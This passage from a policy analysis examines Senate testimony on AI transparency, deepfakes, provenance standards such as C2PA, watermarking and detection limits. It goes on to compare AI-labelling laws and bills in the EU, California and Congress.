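The bank could use this card to decide whether the program suits its customers. A rejected applicant would still not know why they were refused. Strayer recognised that different readers need different information, but he also told the subcommittee that the cards inform consumers. He gave no figures on how many ITI members publish them or how complete they are.

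Later evidence suggests that voluntary documentation is uneven and easy to withdraw. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, risk evaluations and a model's effects after release. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing they used, how people use their models and the models' effects.

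The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, four of which scored in the bottom half. Specific cases are better evidence of decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy used in training. It did not do so in 2025, although it was still among the top scorers. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by the index team, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was significantly late with the model card for Gemini 2.5.

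The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, probably because business customers can demand documentation before they buy and individual consumers cannot. The index also casts doubt on Strayer's link between transparency and adoption. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years, while most leading developers disclosed little. More openness might have increased adoption further, but adoption clearly did not depend on it.

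Krishnan (2023) had already complained in his written statement that leading vendors would not disclose the origin of their training data. He wanted Congress to require standardized, auditable documentation, which he compared to nutrition labels. It would cover where the data came from, what rights the developer has to use it, and how the developer tested it for bias.

Senator Luján made a similar comparison. He had supported "nutrition" labels that help customers compare broadband services. He had also proposed a bill to make terms of service easier to understand, because people accept long agreements without reading them. He wanted equally simple information on when people are dealing with AI, how companies will use their data, and when AI has generated content.

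Broadband labels work because every provider reports the same things, such as price and speed, in the same units. But no single performance measure suits every AI system, since a loan program's error rate would not apply to a writing assistant. Strayer's request for flexibility is reasonable to that extent. However, if each company chooses what to report, customers cannot compare products, and a company can leave out its worst results. Congress could require companies to disclose a few standard facts about every system, including its purpose, the sources of its training data and whether the company trains on users' conversations. It could also set separate performance measures for high-risk uses such as lending.

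## Labelling AI-generated media and recording its origin

At the hearing, in answer to Senator Cantwell, Strayer gave his views on deepfakes (realistic fakes of people or events made with AI), watermarks and provenance (information about how people made and altered a piece of media). His written statement does not discuss deepfakes or mention watermarks or provenance. In her *Opening Statement*, Cantwell (2023) had described the cloned voice that a scammer used on the family in Pierce County. She also mentioned a fake image of a bombing at the Pentagon, which had caused a dip in the stock market.

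### Strayer's answers to Cantwell

Cantwell asked all four witnesses which tools would work best against deepfakes. Strayer spoke last and added two points. He stressed the importance of an open provenance standard, a published specification that any company can use so that one company's software can read another's records. He also said that people would need digital literacy for such tools to work, and that media platforms and consumers should both take part in that effort.

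Cantwell then asked who should be in charge. Strayer said Congress had a very important role and NIST had a key one, because NIST had solved difficult problems before and produced widely accepted standards. He did not say whether Congress should require anyone to use a provenance standard.

For international cooperation, Strayer suggested a group like the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, in which technology companies work together against terrorist material online. He said the forum had grown out of a problem with extremist content in roughly the mid-2000s. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced it on June 26, 2017, according to Microsoft (2017). Facebook's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to Hold First Meeting* (2017) adds that it built on the EU Internet Forum and on the industry's existing shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints of known files.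 Strayer thought a similar group could deal with deepfakes quickly, but by his own dating of the problem, the companies had taken more than a decade to form the first one.

Another weakness of the comparison is that a shared fingerprint only lets one platform recognise a file that another has already found. This would help with copies of the Pentagon image but not with a new fake. The forum's members also wanted to remove terrorist material, whereas most AI-made media is harmless, so companies in a deepfake forum would first have to agree on what to label and what to take down.

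### How an AI-made image loses its history

According to a Tech Policy Press transcript, the same subcommittee displayed a picture of a girl holding a dog after Hurricane Helene in November 2024, with a label identifying it as AI-generated. If someone made a similar picture with a commercial image generator and posted it on a social network as a real photograph, three kinds of tool could reveal where it came from.

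**Signed provenance data** is a record attached to the file. The leading open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. It works as follows:

1. The generator writes a record stating that AI made the picture, with which tool and when.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, which will no longer match if anyone changes the picture, and adds the hash to the record.
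3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. The social network checks the signature with a matching public key and computes the hash again. If either check fails, someone has altered the picture or its record.

Editing programs that support the standard can add their own signed records, so the file carries a history of its changes. However, a screenshot copies the picture without the record, and many websites delete attached data when they compress an upload. Viewers can learn nothing from the missing record, because most genuine photographs have no record either. Gregory said C2PA makes it possible to reconnect a picture with its lost record, but the network still has to look for the record.

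A valid signature also does not make a picture's message true. In the Senate Commerce Committee record, Gregory gave the example of a foreign state television channel that perfectly documents the origin of its footage but is still unreliable. A citizen journalist who leaves out this information for safety may be telling the truth.

**An invisible watermark** is a pattern of very slight pixel changes that the generator makes to a picture. People cannot see the pattern, but matching software can find it. Google had released one such watermark, SynthID, two weeks before the hearing. A detector made for one company's watermark will generally miss another's. The pattern can survive a screenshot, but skilled users can damage or remove it. Hickenlooper mentioned a case in which changing one line of open-source code removed the watermarks from images.

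**After-the-fact detection** needs no cooperation from the generator's maker. Software trained on real and AI-made pictures estimates which kind a new picture is. Gregory warned that these detectors often fail on pictures from unfamiliar generators and that an expert must interpret their results.

Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead when fakes are rare. A detector might catch 90 percent of AI-made pictures and wrongly flag 5 percent of real ones. If a newsroom uses it to check 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-made, it will flag 90 fakes and 495 real pictures, so about 85 percent of its warnings will be wrong. The newsroom can use a warning as a reason to investigate, but should not publish it as a finding.

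Hickenlooper and Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, raised several of these problems in a letter to the White House science office on the day of the hearing. They asked how researchers would stop people from removing, manipulating or counterfeiting watermarks (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2023). Someone could discredit a genuine photograph by adding a counterfeit AI watermark. The senators also asked whether different media and professions would need different systems, and how agencies would educate consumers.

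These tools would have done little for the family in Pierce County, because an ordinary phone call carries no C2PA record, a scammer can choose a voice generator that adds no watermark, and frightened parents are unlikely to run a detector. Strayer's point about digital literacy is more useful here, since parents who know about voice cloning can hang up and call their daughter.

### Krishnan's mandate and Gregory's conditions

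In *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety and Data Security*, Krishnan (2023) went well beyond an open standard. He asked Congress to require every AI model that produces content to mark its output with watermarking and provenance technology, and to require a tool that detects the mark. The rule would cover both closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, and open ones, which anyone can download. He also argued that marking would help developers, who train models on material from the internet and need to know how much of it came from other models, because this can affect performance.

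Krishnan was right to include open models, since anyone who wanted to deceive people would use them if a rule covered only closed ones. But a rule covering open models would be hard to enforce, because a person who runs a model at home can delete the code that adds the mark. Gregory suggested building watermarks in earlier, through the training data or the model itself. He also worried that small companies and independent developers might be unable to build reliable watermarks, which could strengthen the largest AI companies. Krishnan said that marking text remained a challenge.

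Krishnan proposed a national response team modelled on the one the government set up for computer security in the late 1980s. The team would record AI failures and could help track deepfakes across borders, even if their makers ignored C2PA and left them unmarked. Strayer's open standard leaves this problem unsolved, since people who want to deceive others have no reason to adopt the standard.

WITNESS belongs to C2PA, which develops the provenance standard, and Gregory had helped lead C2PA's work on threats and harms. He supported provenance data as long as it showed how someone made a piece of media without identifying that person. Otherwise, an authoritarian government could use the records to find whoever filmed a protest, and a survivor of domestic violence might have to reveal her identity to post a video. He also wanted people to be able to remove sensitive details from a record.

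In Strayer's view, the law could require a label on AI-made content in some cases, but provenance data for human-made media should always be optional. This distinction is sensible because if every genuine video had to carry this data, viewers would come to treat videos without it as fake, including those from people with old phones or good reasons to stay anonymous.

Gregory was also concerned that people dismiss real recordings as AI-made, a tactic known as the **liar's dividend**, which he said WITNESS encountered very often. A photographer who chooses to attach provenance data can answer such a claim, but a journalist who receives an unmarked recording needs detection tools and someone who can use them. In March 2023 WITNESS had begun testing a service that connects local journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts, and it had handled cases in Spanish, Arabic and Russian. He told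 Senator Luján that many detection tools work less well in languages that aren't widely used. Gregory wanted the government to help more journalists get detection tools and the skills to use them, though he warned that people can use a fully public detector to refine their fakes until it no longer detects them.

### Political advertisements

Senator Klobuchar wanted rules for political advertisements. Within the hour before she spoke, she and Senators Hawley, Collins and Coons had introduced a bill against using fraudulent AI-generated content, such as a fake candidate, in these advertisements. She thought such fakes would confuse voters even with a label. She favoured disclaimers and watermarks for other AI-made political advertisements, with an exception for satire. Gregory agreed that elections were a good place to start, with both a visible label and data that software can read.

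Campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections often seem to have left out such labels. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it, according to an October 2026 Fortune article, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...*. Some campaigns had used AI only to replace stock footage, while others had made deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Texas Senate candidate.

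Many states have their own rules on political deepfakes, so the figure does not measure voluntary disclosure alone. It also counts both harmless and deceptive uses. But a label could make an advertisement less convincing, which gives campaigns a reason to omit it even when an open standard exists. Klobuchar's two-part approach fits the evidence better than a single labelling rule, because a false monologue can harm a candidate in a way that artificial stock footage does not.

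### What voluntary labelling has achieved

When Strayer testified, C2PA had already published an open standard, so the main problem was getting companies to use it. Seven leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to develop ways of marking AI-made content. But Gregory told the senators in written answers that no common system for watermarks or provenance data was widely used yet.

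Two tests from October 2025 found that social networks often failed to tell users that media was AI-made. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several platforms, and only about 30 percent received a correct label. These tests covered particular files at one time, and platforms can change their systems. Still, the Post's test shows that viewers may not learn that a video is AI-made even when its generator follows the standard, because the platform may not pass the information on.

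Music services have relied more on people declaring their own use of AI. Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* reports that Apple Music introduced tags in March 2026 for record labels and distributors to declare AI-made recordings, artwork and compositions. Spotify began testing AI credits in April, but only for artists who choose to disclose. Such systems suit honest musicians but will miss anyone who uploads a cloned voice without disclosing it.

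Even when viewers see a label, it may not undo the effect of a fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many viewers still relied on the confession when judging the person, even if they had seen and believed a warning. Similarly, in the chatbot experiments, a plain AI label hardly changed how far people were persuaded. Labels help people who want to check a source, but a person falsely accused in a deepfake also needs a way to have it removed.

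### Laws and bills on marking AI-made media

Legislators in Europe and California have now passed laws requiring many AI generators to mark their output, and a bill in Congress would do the same nationally. The two laws and the bill differ most in what they require of social networks.

| Measure | Duties of generators | Duties of social networks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark AI-made audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them | None in this article to display the marks | Applicable since August 2, 2026 |
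| California AI Transparency Act | Embed hidden data in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detector | Large platforms must show available provenance data and not knowingly remove it | Generator duties since August 2, 2026; platform duties from January 1, 2027 |
| AI Labeling Act of 2026 | Add a visible label and a machine-readable record, and make detection possible | Large platforms must label marked content and leave the record in place | Bill, not law |

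The EU gave providers of generators already on the market a few more months to comply. Article 50 also requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter rules for art and satire. California's law covers generators with more than one million monthly users, so it does not apply to many small developers. A company that licenses its model to others must withdraw the licence if it learns that a customer has disabled the marking. This gives business customers a strong reason to keep the marking on, but withdrawing a licence does not delete a copy of an open model from someone's computer.

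Congress has considered several bills on labelling and provenance. Cantwell told the hearing that she planned to introduce legislation, and in 2024 she sponsored the COPIED Act, which would have had NIST develop standards for provenance and watermarks. The law firm Mintz (2024) reported in September that the bill was still in committee. Senators Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, reintroduced the AI Labeling Act in June 2026, and Senator Warner's office (2026) announced the bill on June 25.

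The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) combines ideas from several of the 2023 witnesses. It would require both marks and access to detectors, as Krishnan proposed. As Gregory had wanted, the record would not have to identify the user, but it would identify the AI system, its version and the time of creation. NIST would set up a working group within 90 days, and the group would publish technical standards within a year after that. The Federal Trade Commission could then approve standards, and companies that followed them would count as complying with the law.

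These provisions would provide the open standard and the leading role for NIST that Strayer asked for. They would also impose a mandate, which he neither requested nor opposed in his answers to Cantwell. ITI later called for a single national framework, which could also affect California's law, depending on how Congress worded it.

The bill would require labels only on media that a reasonable person would think was made without AI, and only where AI had materially changed the meaning. A realistic picture of a flooded hospital would need a label, but a cartoon dragon would not. This is consistent with Strayer's preference for rules in proportion to risk, although companies would face difficult decisions about edited photographs. The bill would cover platforms with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States or more than $1.5 billion in annual revenue. It would also penalise people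 who knowingly falsify marks to deceive others or sell tools for that purpose, but would allow researchers to test the marks.

The bill's labelling duties do not cover text, on which the working group would only make recommendations. The Authors Guild still praised the bill, saying that readers deserve to know whether a human wrote what they are reading, according to *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, from Senator Curtis's office. Leaving text out is reasonable while it remains so hard to mark, since people can copy or rephrase a passage without keeping any hidden signal.

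The evidence favours a mandate that covers both large generators and large platforms. Voluntary standards gave companies a common format, but in the 2025 tests platforms often did not use it to inform viewers. California's platform duties and the federal bill address that problem directly, while Europe's marking rule does not solve it alone. A mandate will work best on ordinary users and established companies. To deal with scammers who use unmarked tools, the government will still need to investigate fraud, and journalists will still need help with detection.
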